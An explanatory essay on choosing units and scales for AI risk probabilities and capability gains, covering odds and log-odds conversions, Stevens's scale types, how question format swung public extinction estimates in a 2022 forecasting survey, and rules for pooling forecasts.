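# Choosing units and scales for reporting AI risk probabilities and capability gains

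## The scales in use and what each one allows

Most published numbers about artificial intelligence (AI) and its dangers are probabilities or rates. Forecasters estimate how likely AI is to cause some harm by some date, and laboratories and outside evaluators measure how often an AI system succeeds at a set of tasks. Any such number can be written as a percentage, odds, the logarithm of the odds, "1 in X", or a count of nines. Converting between these forms takes a line of arithmetic and loses no information. The choice of form still matters because it affects how people answer a question, what readers conclude from the answer, and the average calculated from several forecasts.

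A case from November 2026 shows how different the same change can look on different scales. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work over many steps, speed up its own research. Researchers gave the agents tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours. The agents finished 23% of them without human help in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Here are five correct descriptions of that change, each with its calculation and the result of repeating the change, measured the same way, from 46%.

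| Description | Calculation | Same step again from 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 23 percentage points more | 46 − 23 | 69% |
| Twice the success rate | 46 ÷ 23 | 92% |
| 30% fewer failures | 54 ÷ 77 = 0.70 | 62% |
| Odds 2.85 times as high | (46 ÷ 54) ÷ (23 ÷ 77) | 71% |
| 1.05 more in log-odds | ln 2.85 | 71% |

The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast. Still, someone who remembers the change as a doubling would extrapolate to a very different result from someone who remembers it as a 30% cut in failures. A third doubling, from 92%, is impossible. The odds figure is the ratio of the success rates divided by the ratio of the failure rates, 2 ÷ 0.701, so it is larger than either change alone. The same rise can be described as "up 23 percentage points" or "up 100%", but "up 23%" would be wrong.

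The scales can even disagree about which of two changes is bigger. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. That gain of 22 percentage points is one point smaller than the gain on the shorter tasks, and failures also fell by less (25% against 30%). But the success rate grew more on the longer tasks (2.7 times against 2 times), and so did the odds of success (3.6 times against 2.85 times). The one-point gap is probably too small to rely on. The main weakness of these figures, on any scale, is that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so stronger models and better delegation could each explain the rise, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) pointed out.

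Mixing forms within one sentence is worse than choosing a poor one. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes the same OpenAI report by comparing a 46% completion rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks with a 75% failure rate on inference coding, which is writing code that runs finished models. The contrast is easier to judge as 46% success against 25%, or as 54% failure against 75%.

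### Definitions and conversions

Write p for a probability, a number from 0 to 1. The other forms follow from it.

- Odds = p ÷ (1 − p), and in the other direction p = odds ÷ (1 + odds). A probability of 20% gives 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or odds of 1 to 4.
- Log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, and in the other direction p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)). At 50% the log-odds are 0; below that they are negative, above it positive.
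- The 1-in-X format has X = 1 ÷ p. A larger X means a smaller probability, which catches some readers out.
- Nines = −log₁₀(probability of failure). A system that works 99.9% of the time fails with probability 0.001 and has three nines.

The number of nines depends on which outcome counts as the failure, so the conversion table has two columns for them. The column for disaster forecasts counts the event as the failure, while the one for evaluations of task completion counts the event not happening as the failure.

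| Probability | 1 in X | Odds | Log-odds | Nines, event = failure | Nines, event = success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000033% | 30,000,000 | 1 to 29,999,999 | −17.22 | 7.48 | 0.00 |
| 0.00033% | 300,000 | 1 to 299,999 | −12.61 | 5.48 | 0.00 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 to 19 | −2.94 | 1.30 | 0.02 |
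| 10% | 10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 4.35 | 1 to 3.35 | −1.21 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 46% | 2.17 | 1 to 1.17 | −0.16 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 1.001 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
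| 99.99% | 1.0001 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.21 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

For the small probabilities at the top of the table, odds and probability are nearly equal. The odds are 1 ÷ (1 − p) times the probability p, a factor of 1.001 at 1 in 1,000, 1.01 at 1%, 1.11 at 10% and 1.25 at 20%. At even chances the odds (1) are double the probability (0.5), and Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of clinical trials gives the example of a risk of 0.95, which is odds of 19. Whether a survey recorded odds or a probability therefore hardly matters for a catastrophe forecast of 1 in 1,000, but confusing the two changes a forecast of 20% by a quarter.

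Odds are also ambiguous because statisticians and bookmakers write them in opposite orders. Statisticians put the chance of the event first, so a 20% probability is 1 to 4, while bookmakers put the possible winnings before the stake and write the same probability as 4 to 1. Anyone who asks for odds in a questionnaire has to specify which order to use.

Log-odds are the only one of these forms in which swapping an event for its opposite simply reverses the sign. The swap turns the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), upside down, which reverses the sign of their logarithm. A 99.99% chance that nothing goes wrong is +9.21, and a 0.01% chance that something does is −9.21. Changes in log-odds therefore have the same size, with opposite signs, whether a writer counts successes or failures. The same is true of differences in percentage points, but not of ratios of probabilities. In the OpenAI case, the success rate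 doubled, but the failure rate fell only to 0.70 of its old value. Cochrane warns reviewers that swapping the event can substantially alter a risk ratio, while an odds ratio just becomes its reciprocal (here 2.85 becomes 0.35). Cochrane's rule of thumb is to count the less common outcome.

Some writers use base-10 logarithms, which make the numbers easier to read. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) uses them for a collection of safety thresholds from many industries. On that scale 99.99% is about 4, and the whole-number part is roughly the number of nines. This is because base-10 log-odds equal the last column of the table minus the one before it, and the subtracted value is almost zero near certainty. Multiplying base-10 log-odds by 2.303 converts them to natural log-odds. Without a stated base, "log-odds of −4" could mean 1 in 10,000 (base 10) or about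 1.8% (natural), so a report needs to state the base.

The logarithmic forms break down at 0% and 100%. An event with probability 1 has infinite odds, and a system that never fails has infinitely many nines. This is perhaps a useful warning against claiming certainty in forecasts, but it is a nuisance for test results, since an AI model that passes 50 tasks out of 50 has an observed success rate of 100% and no finite log-odds. Statisticians who compare two groups in a trial usually handle such zeros by adding half a case to every count, as Cochrane describes. A score of 50 out of 50 then becomes 50.5 successes to 0.5 failures, or odds of 101 to 1, whereas 500 out of 500 becomes 1,001 to 1. The higher odds come from the longer test as much as from anything about the model.

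The mathematician Terence Tao proposed nines as a general unit of risk in *Nines of safety* (2021), with a caution that applies to every form in the table. The number of nines depends on how many people face the danger and for how long, and more people or more time means fewer nines. "A 1 in 10,000 risk from AI" therefore has no definite meaning unless its author gives a period and says who bears the risk. The thresholds that Zamalloa-Chion collected show the size of the effect. One American standard for bridges allows a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a typical service life of 75 years, or about 1 in 320,000 per year. These are 3.63 and 5.51 nines, and the difference is the base-10 logarithm of 75. American rules for rocket launches cap the risk to the public as a whole at 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the risk to the most endangered member of the public at 1 in a million.

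Logarithmic units are useful when small probabilities are multiplied, because the units can simply be added. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times (two nines of reliability) and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times (four nines). If one underlying flaw can defeat both safeguards, their failures are not independent, and the true figure could be close to two nines.

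### Which statements a scale supports

This arithmetic doesn't settle which comparisons are legitimate. The literature on that question began in the 1930s, when a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a human sensation such as loudness, and could not agree. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the members disagreed about what "measurement" means, and that there are several kinds. He classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry.

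The nominal scale, the weakest kind, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives only order. In Stevens's example, the hardness of minerals, the numbers can be replaced with any others that still rank harder minerals higher. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, and values can be rescaled only by multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (°F = 1.8 × °C + 32). A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero and can be rescaled only by multiplying by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet.

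It follows that a statement is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. "20°C is twice as hot as 10°C" fails this test because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. The ratio depends on the thermometer's arbitrary zero. "The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C" passes, because both rises are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Stevens made the same point about time. Dates form an interval scale because a calendar's starting point is arbitrary, while durations form a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one.

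Probabilities leave almost no room for rescaling. Zero means that the event cannot happen and one means that it must, so neither endpoint can be moved. Even multiplying by a constant is ruled out, since doubling 0.6 gives 1.2. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, used percentages as an example of ordinary data that fit none of Stevens's four types. They preferred an older list by Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, which includes "counted fractions", which are bounded at both ends, "amounts", which start at zero and have no upper limit, and "balances", which have no limit in either direction. In those terms, converting a probability to odds turns a fraction into an amount, and converting it to log-odds turns it into a balance.

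All five descriptions of OpenAI's result therefore pass the test of meaningfulness. The test does rule out ratio claims on scores with an arbitrary zero, such as "twice as capable" or, for temperatures in Celsius, "twice as hot". Whether the indices that rank AI models are even interval scales is a separate question. Stevens allowed logarithms only for ratio scales, which have a true zero, so one can take the logarithm of odds or of a duration but not of a temperature in Celsius.

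The test cannot determine which form to use for a probability. All the forms put probabilities in the same order (reversed for 1-in-X), but they differ on the size of the gaps between them. Going from 1% to 2% and going from 50% to 51% are equal steps in percentage points, but in log-odds the first is 0.70 and the second is 0.04. The choice of scale therefore determines which changes count as equal, and it should depend on what the number is for.

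Stevens's critics reached a similar view by a different argument. He had also listed the statistics permissible for each scale type, forbidding averages on ordinal scales, and many statisticians thought this did more harm than good. Velleman and Wilkinson retell a parable by the psychometrician Frederic Lord about a professor who sells football shirts and is accused of giving the freshmen unusually low numbers. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway and gets a sensible answer to whether the freshmen got low ones. The parable shows that the choice of statistic depends first on the question being asked and only then on the scale type. The temperature example still holds, because a claim about heat fails if it changes with the thermometer. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, with an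 error that grows as the steps of the scale become more unequal. His scheme is much more useful for checking claims of "twice" or "half" before publication than for banning calculations.

### Three jobs for one number

Readers need to understand a published figure. Some will want to compare it with another figure, and others may combine it with more figures in an average or a longer calculation. Cochrane (2022), in training slides for reviewers, lists closely related criteria for choosing a measure: communication, consistency across populations, and mathematical properties. No scale used in medicine is best on all three criteria, and there is no reason to expect one to be best on all three in other fields.

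In its slides, Cochrane rates the risk difference as the easiest measure to understand. It rates the risk ratio as easier than the odds ratio, but objects that a risk ratio "can mean a very big or very small change". It rates the odds ratio as hard to understand and often misinterpreted. The most common mistake is to read an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. For example, if the probability of success starts at 23% and the odds become 2.85 times as high, a reader who makes this mistake will multiply 23% by 2.85 and expect about 66%, when the correct figure is about 46%.

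Other scales are better for comparing improvements, because percentages cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A success rate of 46% can grow by a factor of at most 2.17, so a later model that reached 100% would show barely more than the doubling that took the agents from 23% to 46%. Differences in percentage points have the same problem. Cochrane gives the example of a treatment that lowers risk by 10 points in one trial. Applying that reduction to patients whose risk is 7% would give a probability of minus 3%. A fixed change in log-odds never produces an impossible value, whatever the starting point. Whether a real improvement stays constant in log-odds from one set of tasks to another is an empirical question.

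The choice of form affects the published figure most when forecasts are combined. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 1 in 2 and another puts it at 1 in 100. The average of the two percentages is 25.5%. The average of the two log-odds, converted back, is about 9%. Averaging the denominators, 2 and 100, gives 1 in 51, or roughly 2%. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, and the first two methods pass the test of meaningfulness. There is little reason to use the third, but writing probabilities as "1 in N" makes it an easy choice. Because single probabilities convert exactly, a forecaster can collect answers in one form, average them in a second and publish the result in a third, as long as the published figure is labeled with the scale used for averaging.

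## Asking people for a very small probability

Converting a probability that someone has already written down loses no information. Asking a person for a probability is less reliable, because the form of the question can change the answer. For very small probabilities, the answer can change by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

A shift of that size appeared in a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts estimated the chances of global disasters and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The institute also asked 912 college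 graduates about the same risks. When they answered in percentages, their estimates fell between those of the two groups, according to the institute's research director in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

The institute then went back to the same people and this time asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. Before they answered, it showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

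| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, in percentages | Same public, as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| From any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The public's estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, and its estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000. The drop for AI is slightly less than 2 percentage points, which would barely show on a chart, but it matters to anyone who uses the numbers to set priorities. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

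The median for AI hardly changed relative to the median for all causes. It was two fifths as large in the first survey and half as large in the second. This compares only medians, but it suggests that people's sense of which risk is bigger is steadier than the probability they give for either.

### What the follow-up changed

The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples of rare events at the same time, so it cannot show which change affected the answers. The order of the questions is also a problem because everyone had already answered in percentages, and some may have taken the second survey, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answers were too high.

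One explanation is that asking for a percentage may pull answers above 1%. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that everyday percentages nearly always lie between 1 and 100, and that people usually switch to odds for anything rarer. Karger has a similar view. He thinks people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of its causing extinction at about 15%.

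But people did give tiny answers in percentage format. In the same survey, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 was 0.001%. At least half the respondents therefore gave answers far below 1% for the nearer date, so the use of percentages alone probably doesn't explain why the 2100 figure was as high as 2%.

The other explanation is that the examples influenced the answers. Both follow-up medians are just below the probability given for the newborn president example, at 1.5 and 3 times less likely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still available. He was unsure whether they were badly calibrated or just meant that the risk was very low. If they meant the latter, their answers only rank the risk against the examples, as Stevens's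 hardness numbers only rank minerals. It is reasonable to think the risk is lower than every example shown, but an analyst who multiplies such an answer by eight billion lives is treating it as a measurement.

Both kinds of anchoring could have affected the answers, as titotal acknowledges. (That essay gives 1 in 30 million as the follow-up figure for extinction from any cause, but that is the figure for AI.) At least one of the public's two answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and both may be.

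An experiment could separate the causes by randomly assigning new respondents to one of four versions of the question. The institute has medians for only two of the versions, and both come from the same people.

| | Answer in percentages | Answer as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| No rare examples | 2% | no data |
| Rare examples shown first | no data | 1 in 30 million |

If the format caused most of the difference in people's answers, those who fill in 1 in X without examples should give denominators in the millions, and those who see the rare examples but answer in percentages should stay near 2%. If the examples caused it, the pattern should reverse. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader proposed something close to the two missing versions. The percentage version would list lightning as 0.0003% and the newborn president as 0.00001%. The 1-in-X version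 would list only fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100). This second list would be useful because it would show whether people's answers move up with common examples as well as down with rare ones.

This experiment would show how much of each figure for extinction came from the questionnaire, but not which figure is closer to the truth. Agreement between surveys doesn't show which is closer either. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a separate study of 395 people in the United States, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, but surveys that collect answers in percentages would share any distortion that percentages cause.

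### Experts and superforecasters

Policy arguments mostly cite the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, so it matters whether those figures would move too. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought they would probably move less than the public's, because the experts mostly had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A reader agreed but replied that the figures could move less and still fall a long way. If the superforecasters' figure fell by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both shifts would be much smaller than the public's, but the results would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000.

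Some evidence supports the employee's view. In a later report on 38 of the tournament's near-term questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were both substantially more accurate than educated members of the public. But skill on questions that resolve within three years is weak evidence that someone can tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

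The response scale can affect even experts' answers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get several thousand probabilities from experts on cancer of the esophagus. The researchers asked them to mark several related probabilities on a horizontal line labeled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts were uncomfortable with the line because it gave them so little to go on, and they tended to space their marks neatly. Superforecasters might do better than subject experts because they work with probabilities all the time.

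By September 2024 the institute had not tried the 1-in-X follow-up on either group. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament paper, focuses on the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters. Its abstract mentions limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events, but not the public survey.

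The institute planned to study the problem directly. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the institute, describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight when a researcher asks them to think about it. The plan was to pay top forecasters to judge very small probabilities, then check the judgments for contradictions and score their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. A year later, Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on events with known rates. Among the first few hundred participants, some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger was not sure the result would hold. The institute does not appear to have published the findings.

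### Scales with room below 1%

Medical researchers met this problem earlier, because many of the risks that patients have to judge are well below 1%. On a 10-centimeter line from 0% to 100%, all of those risks fall within the first millimeter. The magnifier scale adds to this line an enlarged view of the range from 0% to 1%, drawn as a magnifying glass. Respondents who think a risk is that small can mark a point inside the glass.

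In an early test of the two scales, people asked about the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets gave a median of 1 in 100 on the ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. The magnifier made no difference to their answers about likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year. The two scales were otherwise about equally valid, reliable and easy to use. The test also included a "1 in X" scale, which performed poorly and people found very difficult.

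Changing the response scale changed a median answer by a factor of a thousand, which makes it more plausible that asking for percentages inflated the first answers in the extinction survey. But the magnifying glass over the smallest numbers is also a hint to respondents that the researchers expect small answers, which weakens this evidence. The poor result for "1 in X" counts against the survey's follow-up, which relied on that format.

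A scale built to lower people's answers should be tested to check that it lowers only the ones that were too high. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale for Assessing Risk Perceptions* (2005) aimed to test this. In its largest study, 463 undergraduates rated likely and unlikely events. The researchers randomly assigned them to the magnifier scale or a standard one, and also varied whether they received numerical information about the risks. The extinction survey would need to cross scale and information in the same way.

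An online form that accepts only whole percentages has the same defect as the ordinary line. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, researchers told participants that the likelihood of side effects was 0.1% for one medicine and 0.01% for another, then asked them for their own estimates in whole percentages. The smallest answer above zero was 1%, so everyone who did not enter 0% overstated the risk at least tenfold for the first medicine and a hundredfold for the second.

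### Rounding, and what people mean by 50%

Respondents also round their own answers, and researchers sometimes round for them by offering a few broad categories, usually on the grounds that finer answers would be false precision. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, who studied this with colleagues using geopolitical forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories make forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters lose the most accuracy. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. Researchers can score forecasts only if such events sometimes happen, so "very rare" here probably means closer to 1% than to one in a million.

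The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have argued that many people who answer 50% mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. When the event is rare, a few such answers can greatly raise the average. If 90 people out of 100 say 0.1% and the other ten say 50% because they don't know, the average is 5.1%. The median is still 0.1%, which is one reason to prefer it for public surveys.

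Asking for numbers somewhat reduces this pile-up at 50%. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found less of it with numerical probabilities than with verbal ones such as "unlikely". Adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

Sliders can also be too imprecise for very small probabilities. *Touching beliefs*, a study of touchscreen surveys, compared answers given with a slider to answers given by setting out beans, and counted how often people chose 0%, 50% or 100%. Because someone who means 50% can easily stop the slider at 49%, the study treated any slider answer within 2.5 percentage points of one of those values as that value. This allowance is sensible for questions about diabetes or being alive in 20 years, but it would be useless for extinction, since 2% and 1 in 30 million would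 both count as 0%.

titotal describes a milder version of the 50% answer, called humility bias. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may feel that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of no eruption, and so put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high. Unlike 50%, an answer of 5% doesn't stand out in the data, so a researcher has to ask people how they arrived at it.

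### Reference events

Examples of known risks can improve an answer as well as distort it. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and revised her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the correct figure as about 1 in 50,000. The lightning example raised her estimate at least fourteenfold, whereas the examples in the public survey accompanied a huge fall in estimates. One person's good guess proves little, but Rodriguez compared the risk she was estimating with the example, which the respondents who picked the lowest number on the list apparently did not do.

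That suggests asking for the comparison explicitly. Morris describes a method from experimental psychology in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than an anchor such as lightning. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested having people first pick the right power of ten (say, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then narrow the range. This approach doesn't require people to know anything about lightning, but the first range the form offers could itself become an anchor.

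An older method compares the event with a lottery. The respondent chooses between a prize if the event happens and a prize from a lottery with known odds, and the researcher changes the odds until the respondent finds the two equally attractive. The cancer experts in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* often found the lotteries very hard to imagine because they involved rare or unethical situations, and the method was far too slow for thousands of questions.

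Anyone who does use a list of reference events has to define them as carefully as the question. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a unit equal to the count of nines when the event is treated as the failure, and illustrates it with familiar events. Having one's birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, being dealt a royal flush 5.8 and winning the Powerball jackpot 8.1. Being struck by lightning within a given year scores 5.4, or about 1 in 250,000. The institute's list had nearly the same number, 1 in 300,000, for dying from lightning over a lifetime, so a reader who remembers only "lightning" could easily mix up the two.

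Even a well-defined list gives people only a feel for the size of small numbers. Officials can count lightning deaths each year to get a rate, but no such rate exists for extinction caused by AI. Karger suggested working up to questions about extinction through intermediate ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, for which the known rate is a less reliable guide.

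### A procedure for surveys

No study has tested the following steps as a package. They are a reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

1. **State the event and the period.** The tournament counted a fall in the human population to 5,000 as extinction, and many people who hear the word will imagine something less complete. The date matters as much. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* the median was 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500.
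2. **Let people answer below 1%.** Use a box that accepts decimals or a magnifier scale, and avoid sliders and whole-number menus. Offer "don't know" as a separate answer, and ask anyone who enters 50% whether they mean even chances.
3. **Ask in two formats.** Let a random half of the respondents start with percentages and the other half with 1 in X. Then show all of them their own answers in the other format (2% becomes 1 in 50) and let them revise. Keep the first answers, because only those give a clean comparison. The conversion also catches people who took a larger X to mean a larger risk, a mistake that *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes among readers.
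4. **Vary the reference events, or leave them out.** If some respondents see a list that ends at 1 in 1,000 and others see one that ends at 1 in 10 million, the difference between their answers measures how strongly the list pulls.
5. **Publish the format with the figure.** When two formats give very different medians, report both. The plain average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1%, and the average in log-odds is about 1 in 38,000. Neither figure describes what people said. An adequate report of the 2022 result would be: "Median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, among college graduates: 2% when they answered in percentages, 1 in 30 million when the same group later filled in 1 in X after seeing ten events with known probabilities."

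## Averaging several forecasts: the rules and what they assume

People who publish a set of forecasts usually want to combine them into a single figure. If two forecasters put the chance of some disaster at 1% and 10%, the average of their probabilities is 5.5%, and the average of their log-odds, converted back to a probability, is 3.2%. Each rule is correct under some assumption about what the forecasters know and how much of that knowledge they share, so an analyst who uses the rule is making that assumption.

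### Formulas and two worked cases

Suppose N forecasters give the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N.

- Mean of probabilities = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) ÷ N.
- Median = the middle forecast when they stand in order of size.
- Mean of log-odds = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)), where L is the average of the N values of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

Statisticians call the mean of probabilities the linear pool. The mean of log-odds is also called the logarithmic pool, geometric pool or geometric mean of odds, because averaging the logarithms of N odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds together and taking the Nth root. Forecasts of 1% and 10% have odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their product is 1 to 891, and the square root of that is 1 to 29.8, or a probability of 3.2%. Forecasts of 1%, 1% and 60% have log-odds of −4.60, −4.60 and 0.41, which average −2.93, or a probability of 5.1%.

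| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Median | Mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% or 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1%, 1%, 60% | 20.7% | 1% | 5.1% |

An even number of forecasts has no middle one, so the median of 1% and 10% is a midpoint that depends on the scale. Spreadsheets calculate it in whatever units the column holds. With an odd number of forecasts, the median has the advantage of being the same on every scale, but it ignores how far away the other forecasts are. If three forecasts have a median of 1%, the highest could be 2% or 99% without changing it.

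When every forecast is below 50%, averaging log-odds never gives a higher probability than averaging the probabilities directly. Switching to log-odds therefore nearly always lowers the published figure for disaster forecasts, and lowers it more when forecasters disagree more. Forecasts of 4% and 6% average to 5.0% using probabilities and 4.9% using log-odds, a difference too small to matter.

### Evidence that everyone sees

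Suppose both forecasters now see the same news, such as an accident report, and agree on how strongly it bears on the question. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, they each multiply their odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such news if the disaster is coming divided by its probability if the disaster is not coming. In this example, the ratio is 10. The analyst could average the two old forecasts and then update the result, or average the two forecasts after they have been updated. An averaging rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same answer.

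| | Average first, then update | Update first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of log-odds | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Mean of probabilities | 36.8% | 30.9% |

If two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and both agree that a piece of news multiplies the odds by 10, each forecaster's log-odds rise by 2.30. The average log-odds also rise by 2.30, from −3.40 to −1.09 (the figures are rounded), whether the analyst averages before or after applying the news. When the analyst averages probabilities, the order matters. The news raises 1% to 9.2% and 10% to 52.6%, which average 30.9%. Averaging first gives 5.5%, or odds of 0.058, and multiplying those odds by 10 gives 0.58, or 36.8%. A survey that publishes the mean probability can therefore lead to a different answer depending on whether it closed before or after the news, even though everyone agreed on what the news meant.

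*LLM-Prior* (2025) proposes a way to draw probability distributions from language models and combine them. It uses logarithmic pooling partly for this reason and describes it as the only rule with this property, which is true only under further conditions. On a yes-or-no question, the median of an odd number of forecasts also has the property, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same likelihood ratio keeps the forecasts in the same order.

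The failure of the mean of probabilities is also less serious than it looks. Suppose one of the two forecasters is right and the analyst doesn't know which. The news was more likely if the 10% forecast is right, so its arrival is evidence for that forecast. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of the news under a forecast of p is proportional to 1 + 9p, which is 1.09 for the 1% forecast and 1.90 for the 10% forecast. Weighting the updated forecasts in that proportion gives 36.8%, the same as averaging before updating. Keeping the weights equal gives 30.9% because it ignores the evidence about which forecaster is right.

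External Bayesianity also covers only evidence that every forecaster receives, so it doesn't apply when each source has its own data, as *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out. For that case, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed that updating one forecaster on private evidence should have the same effect as updating the pooled forecast on it, a requirement described in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026). The mean of log-odds doesn't meet this requirement. If only one of two forecasters multiplies their odds by 10, the pooled odds grow by a factor of √10, about 3.2, instead of 10. To meet it, a rule has to multiply the forecasters' evidence together instead of averaging it, which is the idea behind extremizing.

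### How the outcomes are grouped

The mean of probabilities has its own consistency property, which matters when a question has more than two possible answers. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% but disagree about the likely cause.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | No catastrophe | Total catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
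| Forecaster B | 9% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Mean of probabilities | 5% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Geometric pool, three outcomes | 3.125% | 3.125% | 93.75% | 6.25% |

With three or more outcomes, geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the geometric means are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.9. They add up to 0.96, so dividing each by 0.96 gives the last row. The total probability of catastrophe is then 6.25%, although both forecasters said 10%. If the survey had asked only whether a catastrophe would happen, every rule would have given 10%.

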